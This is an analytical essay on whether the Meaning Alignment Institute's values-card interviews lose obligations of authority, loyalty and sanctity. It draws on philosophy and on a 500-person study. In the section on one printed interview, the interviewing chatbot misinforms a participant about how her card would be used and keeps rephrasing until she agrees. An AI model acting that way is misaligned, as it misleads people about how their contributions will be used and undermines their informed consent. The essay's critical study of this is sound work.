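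*A Sense of Obligation* (Buchtel et al., 2018) reports similar evidence about China and other places with a Confucian heritage. People from these cultures saw more overlap between what they felt obliged to do and what they wanted to do than people of Western European heritage did, and they felt more positive about acting from obligation. Both groups felt good about doing what they wanted to do, so the main difference was in how they felt about obligation.

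Some expected help in India may still be strategic. People who ignore a strong expectation usually meet disapproval, although expecting help isn't quite the same as enforcing it. Miller and colleagues also studied mostly care, or loyalty when the behaviour involved family. People might find it satisfying to help a cousin who expects it but still resent an uncle who expects obedience.

The results for Americans give Edelman some support, and the 500-person study included only Americans. But people can feel less satisfied without complying for strategic reasons. An American who drives a friend to the airport because the friend was counting on it may enjoy it less than if he had offered, and still believe this is what friends do for each other. The averages also don't show whether religious conservatives, such as those in the life-story study, feel the same way about duty as other Americans.

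Culture could also affect the interview because the chatbot asks about choices, and people disagree about what counts as a choice. *What counts as a choice* (2010) reports that Americans are more likely than Indians to see actions as choices. Indians were more likely to see an action as a choice when it involved responding to someone else than when it didn't. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, found that people in India were slower to choose between options and less likely to go by their personal preferences. They attribute this to a view of agency in which people respond to the wishes and expectations of those who matter to them, and may hold back their own preferences to do so.

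For someone who thinks like this, a parent's expectation could easily be an attentional policy. Their values card might list moments when a parent is relying on them without saying so. The card's format allows this, provided the chatbot doesn't treat the expectation as outside pressure and look for a more personal reason behind it.

### Stories that leave out the obligation

In one of the stories from Brazil and Philadelphia, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week. Suppose he had kept it and told the chatbot about the quiet hour by the grave, the memories that come back to him there and how he tells her the family's news. The chatbot could easily make a values card from this, with policies about moments of stillness and opportunities to remember someone he loves. He would probably approve the card, because it is true.

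He may also believe that he would have no right to stop if the visits came to mean nothing to him, though nothing in his story suggests it. Every visit he describes was both meaningful to him and something he had promised to do, so a listener can't tell which reason would keep him visiting without the other.

The evidence about satisfaction has the same limitation. Indians who say they find it satisfying to help when it's expected of them show that duty and satisfaction can go together. They don't say that satisfaction is why they help, and many of them might think it a strange reason to help their mother.

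People also tell their life stories with hindsight. Haidt thinks these stories are partly made up after the fact, though Mockingbird quotes him as saying they still influence how people behave. The son might have visited for years only because he had promised to, and come to love the visits later. By the time he speaks to the chatbot, he may mostly describe what he loves about them.

Culture can push a story in the same direction. McAdams (2006) argues that each culture gives some life stories more moral prestige than others, and that Americans have traditionally admired stories of personal redemption. He finds these stories especially often among adults who score high on generativity, a concern for the next generation. An American looking back on a hard duty might therefore dwell on how it made them a better person. The chatbot can easily turn that growth into a values card, but the person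 may have accepted the duty before they had any idea they would grow.

The son might mention the obligation if the chatbot instead asked him about a week when he didn't want to go to the grave, and why he went anyway.

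## What does an obligation lose when it is rewritten as a values card?

Suppose the chatbot does ask the son about a week when he didn't want to visit his mother's grave, and he answers that he went because he had promised her. That answer must then be written as a values card. To isolate what the format leaves out, assume that he is sincere and that the interviewer doesn't steer his answer.

*writing out a value*, a guide from the website of Edelman's textbook, describes a value as "a bit of advice about what to attend to" and reduces it to a formula: in a certain context, attend to certain things, so that something meaningful is present. The son can fill in the formula easily. At the cemetery he attends to the quiet and to memories of his mother, so that he stays close to her. But he doesn't think he can turn down a promise the way he could turn down advice that didn't appeal to him that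 week.

An older exercise, much like Edelman's party game, has the same gap. In jxe's *HSC1 Lesson 1 Part 1* (2018), a personal value completes "A good life for me unfolds when I choose to be ___", and a norm completes "People will dislike or reject me unless I seem to be ___". Other sentences cover ideological commitments and goals and fears. The son could write "faithful" in every blank, but none of the sentences would mean that he owes his mother faithfulness.

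These are teaching materials, not the prompts from the 500-person study, so the study's chatbot may have been less strict. They still make it easier to see what a well-made card looks like and where an obligation doesn't fit.

### Following the word of a religious leader

Klingefjord and colleagues give their own example of a rule about authority turned into values. In the abortion scenario, someone might want ChatGPT to tell the girl "Follow the word of the religious leader". They first put this rule under the broad headings of authority and tradition, which they consider too vague to guide a chatbot. They then replace it with two criteria: whether ChatGPT can help the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life who could give her some perspective, and whether it can help her see her life through the eyes of someone older. Both criteria come from real participants, but Klingefjord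 and colleagues pair them with the rule as an illustration, and don't report that anyone who started with this rule ended up with these criteria.

The values card still gives the girl reason to doubt that her own view of the situation is enough, and to respect what older people have learned. But it drops her duty to do what the leader tells her. His position as leader also stops mattering, because an aunt or a doctor could be just as wise. If the leader and the aunt disagree, under the rule she should follow the leader, but the card's criteria only give her two perspectives to think about.

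The institute's earlier report used a milder rule, "Talk to the local religious leader". Finding wise mentors is a fair translation of that rule, since talking to someone doesn't commit you to obeying them. But the paper translates a rule about obedience in nearly the same way, so two participants who disagreed about whether the girl must obey could end up with the same card.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the idea of an exclusionary reason to explain what is special about obedience. Most reasons count for or against doing something, but an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, retells Raz's example of Ann, who has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. She is exhausted and upset after a long day and doesn't trust her own judgement. She turns the offer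 down because she thinks she shouldn't be deciding on the merits in that state, not because she has concluded that it is a bad investment.

Raz thinks mandatory rules and orders work like this. If the girl accepts her leader's authority, his word replaces her own weighing of some considerations, perhaps including how the pregnancy would affect her studies. She doesn't just weigh it alongside her aunt's opinion. It needn't replace her judgment on every consideration, and she might think his authority stops where her life is in danger.

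A values card has no obvious place for this, because it lists things to attend to without marking any of them as a reason to stop considering the others. *Our Tech*, which describes the elicitation chatbot, claims the format captures how a value balances concerns. Even if it does, balancing a concern means giving it some weight, and the girl's obligation is to leave certain concerns out of consideration.

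Many philosophers doubt that exclusionary reasons exist. Himma lists several, including Emran Mian and Stephen Perry, who think Raz is describing ordinary reasons that outweigh the others. Himma argues that nobody needs an exclusionary reason to decide well. He says Ann's decision makes just as much sense if we explain it as the result of weighing ordinary reasons. Her tiredness, for example, could count against making a risky purchase that evening.

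If these critics are right, a card loses less, because it could list the leader's word as a very heavy consideration. But the published cards don't give weights either. The four policies on the Inspiring Discipline card are in no stated order, and a reader can't tell whether one should usually take priority over the others. How people ought to reason can also differ from how a participant thinks she is reasoning. If she tells the interviewer that it isn't her place to weigh the leader's word, her card should reflect that, even if Himma could show her that she doesn't need to think this way.

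Klingefjord and colleagues set this example beside a liberal one. For a participant who answers "Pro-choice", the criteria include whether ChatGPT can encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. That translation also loses something, since "pro-choice" is partly a view about the law. But it keeps what a pro-choice participant most likely wants from the conversation, which is for the girl to decide for herself. The criteria about wise elders also leave the decision with her, which a participant who wanted her to obey was hoping to avoid.

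### Why the leader has authority

The card about wise elders is closer to Raz's view of authority than it looks. It drops obedience but keeps what he thinks usually justifies it, which is wisdom of a kind. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. He answers that a person normally has authority over you if you would better follow the reasons that already apply to you by obeying their directives than by deciding for yourself. On this view, the girl should obey her leader if he is more likely to be right than she is.

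Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that authoritative directives exclude other reasons. But he argues that the fact that you would do better by following someone's directives is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. For example, a financial adviser may understand your savings far better than you do. It would be prudent to follow her advice, but she has no right to order you to.

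Many believers would agree with Darwall. They follow a priest or a rabbi because of the office he holds, and would still follow him if they knew someone wiser. For them, the card about wise elders leaves out both the duty to obey and the reason for it.

### Why it has to be his mother

Loyalty poses a different difficulty because people owe it to someone in particular. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, John Kleinig defines it as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when that requires sacrifice. People come to think of the person or group as "mine or ours". A loyal friend gets up at two in the morning to collect you when your car breaks down, but he wouldn't necessarily do it for your neighbour.

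Values cards are meant to apply widely. *Part of Being*, a checklist from the same textbook site, warns card writers against attentional policies that are too specific to use in several contexts. To test whether their cards were general enough, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards from the scenario each had chosen and from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to their own scenario. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two.

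This result is encouraging for designing a chatbot that will face many new situations, but it may overstate how widely the cards apply, because the system had already picked out cards similar to the participant's own. It is also a reason, under this method, to prefer a version of the son's card that leaves out his mother, since "OPPORTUNITIES to remember someone I love" is useful to far more people than "OPPORTUNITIES to remember Mum".

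The general wording doesn't remove loyalty, though. "Someone I love" refers to different people for each reader, just as "your parents" does in "honour your parents". A card can therefore keep the idea that people should stand by their own family or country, but it may change the reason why they should.

Bernard Williams describes a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might hope that her being his wife was enough. The son's card could add a thought in the same way. He visits his mother's grave because she was his mother and he promised her, but the reason on the card is that visiting lets him remember someone he loves. If he found it easier to remember her at home, the card would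 give him no reason to go out in the rain.

Kleinig discusses a similar problem in R. M. Hare's defence of special obligations. Hare argued that mothers should favour their own children because children would do worse if every mother cared equally for all of them. Kleinig replies that a mother who keeps this general reason in mind may start to question her special obligation. He also thinks Hare may have missed the source of the obligation, which is less the children's need for care than the fact that they are hers. Someone who reads on a values card why families matter could likewise start to question their obligations to their own family.

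A card also has to show why loyalty belongs in the life of the person who has it. Kleinig accepts that loyalties shape people's identities but finds this too "egoistic" to make loyalty a virtue, according to a review of his book *On Loyalty and Loyalties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He puts more weight on the relationships that loyalty expresses and protects. The method's definition doesn't have to be egoistic, because attending to a friend's needs can be part of living well. But a loyal person who is asked what makes a friendship meaningful to them may talk about themselves when they wanted to talk about the friend.

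Loyalty raises some of the same difficulty as authority. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that reasons from special relationships are "presumptively decisive", meaning they settle the matter unless something unusual overrides them. A card that only lists things to notice doesn't show which of them has this status. Kleinig also accepts that a friend can forfeit loyalty through serious wrongdoing and that a greater claim can override it. So a card could leave room for other concerns and still be faithful to most people's loyalty, as long as it showed how much it takes to outweigh that loyalty.

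### What a prohibition leaves to notice

Some rules about sanctity tell people what to refuse, and the advice on writing values cards discourages wording a value that way. *Part of Being* asks whether every attentional policy is something the person wants to attend to, and rules out phrases such as "be free from". *writing out a value* rejects "not having to worry about how I look" as a value because it doesn't name anything meaningful, and tells the writer to ask instead how they can be when they aren't worrying about it.

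This is good advice for someone who is self-conscious. Their worry was getting in the way of something, perhaps being playful with friends, and the card should be about that. But a man might refuse pork because his religion forbids it. Asked how he can be when he isn't eating pork, he might say that he can be mindful that his body belongs to God. His card could include "MOMENTS when a meal reminds me that my body belongs to God". This keeps a real part of sanctity, and perhaps the part he would most like to share with someone outside his religion. But it leaves out the prohibition, so another person could follow the card while gratefully eating pork.

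He could add "SIGNS that a dish contains pork". Most people who look for pork do so only to avoid it, so the method would filter this out as instrumental. For some observant people, checking is itself an act of devotion, so it might stay on their cards. Even then, the card only lists what to look for, and he still needs the rule to know what to do when he finds it.

The abortion scenario has the same problem, with more at stake. A participant who thinks life is sacred might get a card about reverence for life. ChatGPT could follow that card by speaking with equal care about the pregnancy and the girl's own life, and still leave abortion open as an option. The card's attentional policies help someone compare their options, but a prohibition would remove abortion before the comparison starts.

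The study wasn't completely strict about positive wording. Its Religious Adherence card lists "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" as something to attend to. This instructs ChatGPT to take prohibitions seriously, but the card doesn't specify which acts are prohibited.

### When the duty is someone else's too

Suppose the son's father thinks both of his sons ought to visit the grave, but only one does. The father could make a card about honouring the dead, and the other son could read it and decide it isn't for him. He wouldn't be misreading it, because *writing out a value* recommends phrasing a value so that strangers think "I could try being that way!" The card lets him decline, but his father believes he is already obliged to visit.

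This loss is deliberate. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a post that predates the study, Edelman and Klingefjord explain that they designed the interview to filter out collective goals. They also have a language model write the cards so that people with different ideologies can embrace the same one. They want to prevent a contest over which group gets its way, and a card that told everyone else what to do could easily start one.

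The difference matters most when a chatbot's user doesn't already share the value. If the neglectful son asks a chatbot guided by his father's card how to spend his Sunday, it could mention visiting the grave as something he might find meaningful, but it would have no basis for telling him that he ought to go.

An obligation also gives other people a say in when it ends. The son's mother could have released him from his promise before she died, but he couldn't release himself. A values card belongs only to the person who made it, so he can edit it to suit himself without the agreement of anyone who was relying on him.

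### Repaying a debt

These losses would show a bias against loyalty, authority and sanctity only if obligations of fairness did not lose the same things when rewritten. Suppose Nadia borrowed £200 from her colleague Owen and promised to repay him on Friday.

| Feature of the obligation | A binding example | Nadia's debt |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces some of the person's own weighing | A believer shouldn't reopen a question that her leader has settled | Nadia shouldn't reopen the question because she has found a better use for the money |
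| The person owes it to someone in particular | The son made his promise to his mother | Giving the £200 to someone poorer wouldn't repay Owen |
| It forbids something | The man must refuse pork | Nadia has to do something, although one could also say she mustn't keep Owen's money |
| It involves other people | The father thinks both sons are bound | Any borrower has to repay, and Owen can demand the money or let her off |

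A values card for Nadia might list chances to keep her word and moments when she notices what other people have done for her. It would be sincere, but it would leave out almost as much as the son's card does. It wouldn't include the requirement that she stop weighing her options, or the fact that Owen could release her from the obligation. Most of what the format leaves out is common to obligations in general.

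A rule about care is as hard to rewrite as a values card as the rule about pork. "Never hit a child" is a prohibition, and its positive version might be a card about noticing when a child needs patience. A parent could follow that card and still believe that a calm smack is sometimes good for a child.

But the losses don't always affect what people do in the same way. If Nadia follows her card, she will nearly always repay Owen, because keeping her word and remembering his kindness both give her a reason to. She might not repay him if he is rich and has forgotten the loan, and she decides that keeping the money would do more good. By contrast, a girl who follows the card about wise elders can do everything on it and still do the opposite of what her leader told her.

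Nadia can see why she should repay Owen, and a card can point to the same reasons. Obedience is different because someone who accepts a leader's authority agrees to act on instructions she hasn't heard yet and may not find convincing. A card that lists the good reasons behind those instructions won't reliably lead her to the same action, because part of her obligation is to act when she can't see the reasons. So the clearest loss specific to the binding foundations is the duty to obey without being persuaded.

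The loyalty case differs less from Nadia's debt. Anyone could have lent her the money, so "people I have borrowed from" describes Owen well enough. "People I love" describes the son's mother less well, for Williams's reason, but he will usually still go to her grave if he follows the card.

### The good behind the rule

Defenders of the method can reply that losing the rule matters little. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that religious rules and slogans often exist to honour or protect an underlying value. It criticises the World Values Survey for asking people whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, without asking what ways of living they think faith protects. The institute expects that people who disagree on the survey question would agree much more about the reasons.

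Rewriting an obligation as a values card has considerable advantages. Someone who knows what a rule is for can apply it where the rule gives no guidance. If Owen dies before Friday, Nadia can work out that she should pay his family. If the girl's leader is cruel, or she has no leader, ChatGPT can still help her find someone wise. A chatbot also talks to people of every religion, so it couldn't tell them all to follow the same leader.

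The reply works less well when a rule protects something by taking the decision away from the person. Ann refuses to decide because she is tired, and explaining that the purpose is to make good investments doesn't make her less tired. A community might likewise think that a frightened teenager will judge badly and that following a trusted leader is safer. If so, encouraging her to gather perspectives and decide for herself could remove the protection, even if its purpose is still described well. The community might be wrong that the rule works, but identifying the rule's purpose doesn't settle that question.

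A purpose can also be so general that it no longer identifies the original commitment. Edelman and Klingefjord say their interview can start from "white supremacy", which they don't count as a value, and arrive at a motivation such as "protecting my community". In that case they intend to discard the original commitment, and nearly everyone will approve. But the same procedure takes a believer from obeying God to respecting wisdom, and she may think it dropped the only part that mattered. The format doesn't give interviewers a separate way to decide which commitments to keep.

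The hardest case for the reply is someone like Miriam, for whom obedience is itself the good. If the chatbot asks what good thing the Sabbath rule makes possible, she can truthfully answer that it lets her obey God. Any further answer, such as rest or time with her family, would be Daniel's. Some believers think God's commands also protect human goods. Miriam may agree, but she would still say that she doesn't obey for those goods.

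### A card that keeps the obligation

This needn't be the end of it. The definition has room for Miriam's obedience if living well means living as God requires, so a neutral interviewer could accept her answer and write something like this:

| Part of the card | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Keeping God's Commands |
| Attentional policy | COMMANDMENTS that apply to what I am about to do |
| Attentional policy | RULINGS from those with the authority to interpret them |
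| Attentional policy | MOMENTS when I start looking for an exception that suits me |
| Attentional policy | OPPORTUNITIES to obey before I understand the reason |

This card keeps much more of the obligation than the card about wise elders does. The second line mentions authority where the study's criteria mention wisdom, so experience alone no longer qualifies an aunt. The third comes close to an exclusionary reason, because Miriam notices when she has begun to weigh something she believes isn't hers to weigh. The fourth covers obeying without being persuaded. All four are positive enough for *Part of Being*, and they could even cover prohibitions, since the commandments in the first line include those against work on the Sabbath.

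The card might still fail other items on the checklist. *Part of Being* tells writers to check that a value isn't "an internalized norm" or a way to meet other people's expectations. Miriam's community taught her the commandments and expects her to keep them, so a strict reader could reject the whole card. The checklist also requires that attending to the things on the card feels meaningful in itself, and in some weeks it doesn't for Miriam. The definition in the 2024 paper has neither requirement, so whether Miriam gets her card could depend on which version of the method the interviewer follows.

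If she does get it, the card should also remain intact through the next step. It has nothing in common with Daniel's card, so there would be no reason for the system to merge them.

The card still doesn't commit anyone else to keeping the Sabbath. Adding "SIGNS that my neighbours are neglecting the day" would have Miriam monitor her neighbours without explaining why they are bound. The card would also stop describing Miriam if she stopped caring about the commandments. But she believes she would still be bound by them, just as Nadia would still owe Owen £200 if she lost all interest in paying him back.

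## What happened to religious and authority-based answers in the 500-person study?

Miriam is invented, but a real participant in the 500-person study had a similar view of God's commands, and hers is the only interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full. She chose the abortion scenario, and her opening answer got the highest ideology rating of all the opening answers to that question. Her interview can show how a religious answer changes as it becomes a values card, but not how often that happens.

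### From "life is sacred" to "Religious Adherence"

The participant, a Christian, begins by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want, which means not having the abortion. She adds that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that ending the pregnancy would be murder. With these reasons, she appeals to authority, sanctity and care.

The chatbot replies that she seems to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and it asks about a time she made a decision based on these values. Instead of describing one, she says that God forbids killing, that people had ways to end pregnancies in ancient times too, and that God never exempted babies from the law. This is an argument about what a law covers, and it contains nothing the chatbot can write down as an attentional policy.

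The chatbot asks again, this time about a difficult decision in which her faith guided her, without mentioning the sanctity of life. She instead describes a time in college when her faith didn't guide her. She thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot's instructions are based on the assumption that people have stories about living by their values. But someone may hold a rule firmly because she once came close to breaking it, in which case her most important story is about a time when she didn't live by it.

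When the chatbot asks what stands out about that time, she says she has matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot summarizes this as valuing maturing and reflecting, which can change a person's perspective. Where the change led is presumably what matters to her, but the summary would fit equally well if she had lost her faith and become pro-choice.

She goes on to say that she now thinks about how others would feel. Back then she was scared and worried, and didn't fully consider the outcome of her actions. The chatbot lists her fear and worry among the things she pays attention to when she decides, although she had only said that she remembered them. Then she brings the conversation back to the Bible, which she says tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance. The chatbot asks whether consulting it makes her more confident and more aligned with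 her values. She says yes to both, nearly in the chatbot's own words, and it shows her this card:

| Part of the card | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Religious Adherence |
| Summary | ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. |
| Attentional policy | SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions |
| Attentional policy | FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles |
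| Attentional policy | ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs |
| Attentional policy | CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs |

The card doesn't mention the sanctity of life, the baby's pain or other people's feelings, so the interview removed care as well as sanctity. That doesn't fit the idea that the interview keeps individualizing concerns and drops binding ones. Authority remains in an altered form. She had said that the Bible tells Christians what to do, and the card has ChatGPT help people follow whatever religion they already have.

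The card does mention loyalty, but the participant never used that word or "blessing". GPT-4 may have added them, or they may come from somebody else's interview, because the system shows people an existing card when it finds a match. Someone counting the cards that mention loyalty would include this one, even though she hadn't talked about loyalty.

The card format is hard to blame for the loss of the sanctity of life, because the chatbot never asked about it again after its first reply. The chatbot's instructions suggest asking what good thing a rule is meant to make possible, but it didn't. It could also have asked how she can tell when someone is treating a life as sacred, and her answer might have made an acceptable card.

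Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success. They think it found her constitutive attentional policies, and they call the card "a substantial reduction in ideology". That description is fair if "life is sacred" was a slogan obscuring something she cared about more, but if the sanctity of life was what she cared about, the interview replaced that value with another.

The Meaning Alignment Institute says that a marketing slogan or a new social norm is unlikely to reach the moral graph, because the chatbot interviewing people keeps asking what they care about more deeply. This is meant to protect against manipulation, but the chatbot would ask the same questions of someone whose family has kept a norm for generations.

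### "Only with fellow Christians"

The participant first reacts to the card with "Yes exactly", but only if the user is a Christian. She believes other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her faith.

The chatbot tells her that the card is specific to her personal values and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, though it could have offered to write "Christian" on the card. She says no again, because encouraging people to follow a false religion would be a lie. The chatbot explains that the process concerns how ChatGPT should interact with her specifically, and asks whether the card is right for that purpose. She agrees, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanks her for submitting her value, and the interview ends without a revised card.

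The chatbot misinformed her about the purpose. The Meaning Alignment Institute wants to use the moral graph to make one model that works for Republicans, for Democrats and across cultures. Values in the graph apply in particular contexts, so her card wouldn't guide every conversation, but it could guide conversations with strangers of any faith, which is not the use she approved.

Each arrow in the moral graph has a context, so the graph could have recorded her condition as "when advising a Christian". But a language model writes the contexts from the scenarios, so a participant can't attach one to her own card.

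A developer could have good reasons to reject the condition, because a chatbot that serves people of every faith can hardly support only one of them. Telling her so would have been more honest than rephrasing the question until she said yes. It would also have shown whether she still wanted to submit the card.

### Evidence that participants felt represented

The survey results favour the method much more than this interview does. 97% of participants arrived at a values card, including people who started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". In the survey afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented.

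According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans were even more positive about the process than Democrats. They more strongly endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for, more often said the process had clarified what was important to them, and were more willing to trust it to produce a wise version of ChatGPT. Republicans on average give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, so one would expect them to be less positive than Democrats if the interview mainly removed these concerns.

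This is the best evidence against a filter, though party is an imperfect measure of religious belief, since some Republicans care mostly about taxes and some Democrats are devout. The institute also mentions that Republicans and Democrats arrived at slightly different values in their interviews, so the chatbot wasn't turning everyone's answers into the same values.

Participants also rated the process higher than people in the pol.is studies rated theirs, on every relevant question that Klingefjord and colleagues compared. This is some evidence that participants didn't mind having their rules translated into values, since pol.is lets people submit a statement like "Abortion is murder" without translating it. However, pol.is users spend much of their time voting on other people's statements, whereas the chatbot asks people about their own lives. Many people would probably feel better represented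 after a conversation like that, whatever card it produced.

Averages for the whole sample can't rule out a problem in one group. Suppose a fifth of the participants began with a binding obligation, and a third of those didn't feel well represented. If about one in twenty of the other participants felt the same way, the overall share who felt well represented would still be 89.1%, even though people with a binding obligation were about six times as likely to feel poorly represented.

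The party comparison makes such a large gap less plausible, at least if most of the people affected were Republicans. But it wouldn't reveal a gap between social classes. In the interviews from Brazil and Philadelphia, people of low social status were more likely to give only a rule as their reason, and the institute had not yet tested whether its results depended on income.

### What the ideology rating measures

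Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether people who began with ideological answers felt less well represented. They used the language model's ideology scores to sort the opening answers into "not ideological", "slightly ideological" and "very ideological", and compared the groups' average answers to a survey question. They found no correlation.

The rating would be poor evidence about binding concerns if it measured only political ideology, but its prompt also counts strong judgments about how other people live. Some invented answers to the girl in the abortion scenario show which concerns this is likely to pick up:

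| Answer | Main concern | Judges how others should live? | Political slogan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She must obey her parents" | Authority | Yes | No |
| "Nobody has the right to destroy what God made" | Sanctity | Yes | No |
| "Anyone who shames her is cruel" | Care | Yes | No |
| "My body, my choice" | Freedom | Not obviously | Yes |
| "Make sure she is safe" | Care | No | No |

The first two answers would probably get high ratings, so the highly rated group should include many people who made claims about authority or sanctity. That makes the finding somewhat relevant to binding concerns.

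But that group should also contain people with pro-choice slogans. If those people were especially pleased with their cards and the religious participants were disappointed, the group's average could match everyone else's. To find out, one would have to separate the answers by content as well as by how ideological they sounded.

The study's question makes the rating harder to interpret. It is hard to say how ChatGPT should advise a pregnant girl without implying something about how she should live, and a forceful answer can easily look like an attempt to persuade, which also counts under the prompt. The ratings may therefore partly reflect how directly people answered. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report checking the ratings against human judgment.

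The survey also asked in a single question whether the values participants had "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, so someone who disliked her own card but liked the ones she voted for could still agree. Most participants were satisfied, so there was little dissatisfaction for the rating to predict.

The rating also affects what counts as an improvement. A card that drops "you would be committing murder" will look less ideological because it no longer judges anyone. But that judgment may be the main thing someone who believes abortion is murder wanted to express. A lower rating could therefore mean that the card removed a slogan or that it removed an obligation.

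### How people can approve a card that leaves something out

The participant with the Religious Adherence card objected to it repeatedly, always about helping people of other faiths. She didn't complain that the card left out the sanctity of life. Since she was willing to object, this is some evidence that she didn't think she had lost that value.

The participant may have been reading opposition to abortion into the card. She had already said that God's law forbids abortion. On her understanding of Christianity, if ChatGPT helps a Christian girl adhere to her religious beliefs, it will help her not to have an abortion, whether or not the card mentions abortion.

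Other readers won't read the same belief into the card. Many Christians think abortion is sometimes permissible, and a model could follow the card by helping a girl act on that view. The participant would probably be horrified. Her approval shows that the card fits her beliefs, but the moral graph contains only the card.

This is one reason satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing went missing. Another is that the survey had no question about whether anything was missing, and someone with several concerns can truthfully approve a card about one of them.

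The chatbot may also influence what people think they value. *Our Tech* claims that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on values that merely sound good. The published interview doesn't show much of a check. Before writing the card, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant more confident and more aligned with her values. A religious person is unlikely to say no. Asking what she would do if the Bible made her less confident would have been more informative.

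The Meaning Alignment Institute goes further than the survey figures, claiming that people thought the cards represented what they cared about even better than their own earlier answers did. This is close to the right comparison. If the claim holds for people who began with a religious command, many of them saw the change as a gain. It would be more convincing if participants had compared the two texts side by side, after being told accurately how developers would use the card.

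It would be better still to show people what a model does with their card. The participant in the published interview, for example, could read ChatGPT's reply to a Christian girl who thinks her faith allows an abortion, and say whether it was the advice she had wanted to give. The institute planned to generate responses from the cards and check that participants felt the responses represented their values as they had meant them. It also warned that participants had judged only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked.

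### Advising a stranger

Even without a filter, the study might have produced few cards about obedience, because participants were saying what a chatbot should consider when advising someone they had never met, rather than how they would live or what they would tell their own daughters.

People often give strangers more freedom. A priest who tells his parishioners that abortion is forbidden might ask a distressed woman on a train whether she has someone to talk to, because he isn't her priest, even though he hasn't changed his mind about abortion. Someone who takes authority seriously has a particular reason to want ChatGPT to hold back, because it has no authority in anyone's church or family. For that person, "Talk to your pastor" may show more respect for authority than a direct instruction from a chatbot.

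The Meaning Alignment Institute sees this kind of question as an advantage. It says people agree much more about what a model should consider than about exactly how it should respond, and that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for answering the girl despite their different views about abortion. The cards are therefore evidence of how people think a chatbot should give advice, but much weaker evidence of what those people believe about abortion or would do themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a human in the same situation.

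No study seems to have tested how much this affects binding concerns. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, link religiosity to greater openness to seeking moral advice from AI, which is a reason not to assume that religious people want chatbots to stay out of moral questions. In their analysis, this is mainly because religious people are more inclined to seek moral guidance from many sources, and to a lesser extent because they see AI as having more authority as a moral adviser. But wanting advice from a chatbot is different from wanting it to give orders or deciding what it should tell someone else.

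The effect probably varies between scenarios. The girl asks what she should do, which invites an answer about her own choice. The parent asks how to make a son behave properly, which assumes parental authority, so an adviser can both respect the parent's wishes and support authority. The request about the January 6th weapons isn't for personal advice.

Even in the abortion scenario, people arrived at different values. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and these produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", accounted for only 22% of the conversations.

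The advice-giving role can't explain why the prohibition on abortion disappeared in the published interview. The participant answered the same question about ChatGPT as everyone else, and her first response was that the girl mustn't have an abortion. She was willing to tell a stranger what to do, so something later in the interview removed the prohibition.

The role does help explain her argument with the chatbot. The chatbot asked about her own faith, and she objected when it turned her way of living into advice for other people, in a card about "the user's religious beliefs". If the card had been about her own life, with a line such as "MOMENTS when I need the Bible's guidance", she would have had no reason to bring up Muslims and Buddhists.

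Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the participant's role and the interview method independently. Half the participants would say what they would consider in their own lives, and half would say what a chatbot should consider. Within each half, some interviewers would look for the value beneath a rule and others would record the rule as stated. If binding concerns were rare whenever people advised through a chatbot, even when the interviewer accepted rules, the role would explain why. If they were rare only when the interviewer looked beneath the rules, the explanation would be the interview method.

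Part of this comparison can be made with existing answers. The pol.is study on abortion used the same question about ChatGPT and accepted statements as people wrote them. The team started it with the first 25 opening answers from the chatbot interviews. Comparing those statements with the abortion cards would keep the advice-giving role the same and change only the format.

### Counting the cards, and later studies

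Neither the paper nor the Meaning Alignment Institute's report gives the number of cards that express loyalty, authority or sanctity. The "Religious Adherence" card shows that a card with some such content can reach the graph, but one card out of 85 doesn't establish how often that happens. The institute released data from the study and a tool for exploring the graph, so other researchers could try to count them.

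To test for a filter, researchers would have to count people as well as cards, because after merging, a single card can represent one participant or many. They would also have to read the opening answers. Suppose 60 people began with a binding concern and 20 ended with one, while 200 began with care or fairness and 150 ended with one of those. The interview would have kept a third of the binding concerns and three quarters of the others, which would be strong evidence of a filter. If only 20 people had begun with a binding concern and all 20 had kept it, the cards would look the same even though there was no filter.

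The Meaning Alignment Institute intended to follow the study with a global one, using 100 scenarios instead of three. By 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a new, larger moral graph. The institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, describes a large graph in progress as "synthetic", which suggests that language models supplied the values in place of participants. Such a graph couldn't show what happens to people's concerns in an interview. In the final report on Manifund, a fundraising website, Klingefjord says that other sources completed the funding and refers readers to the institute's newsletter for updates.

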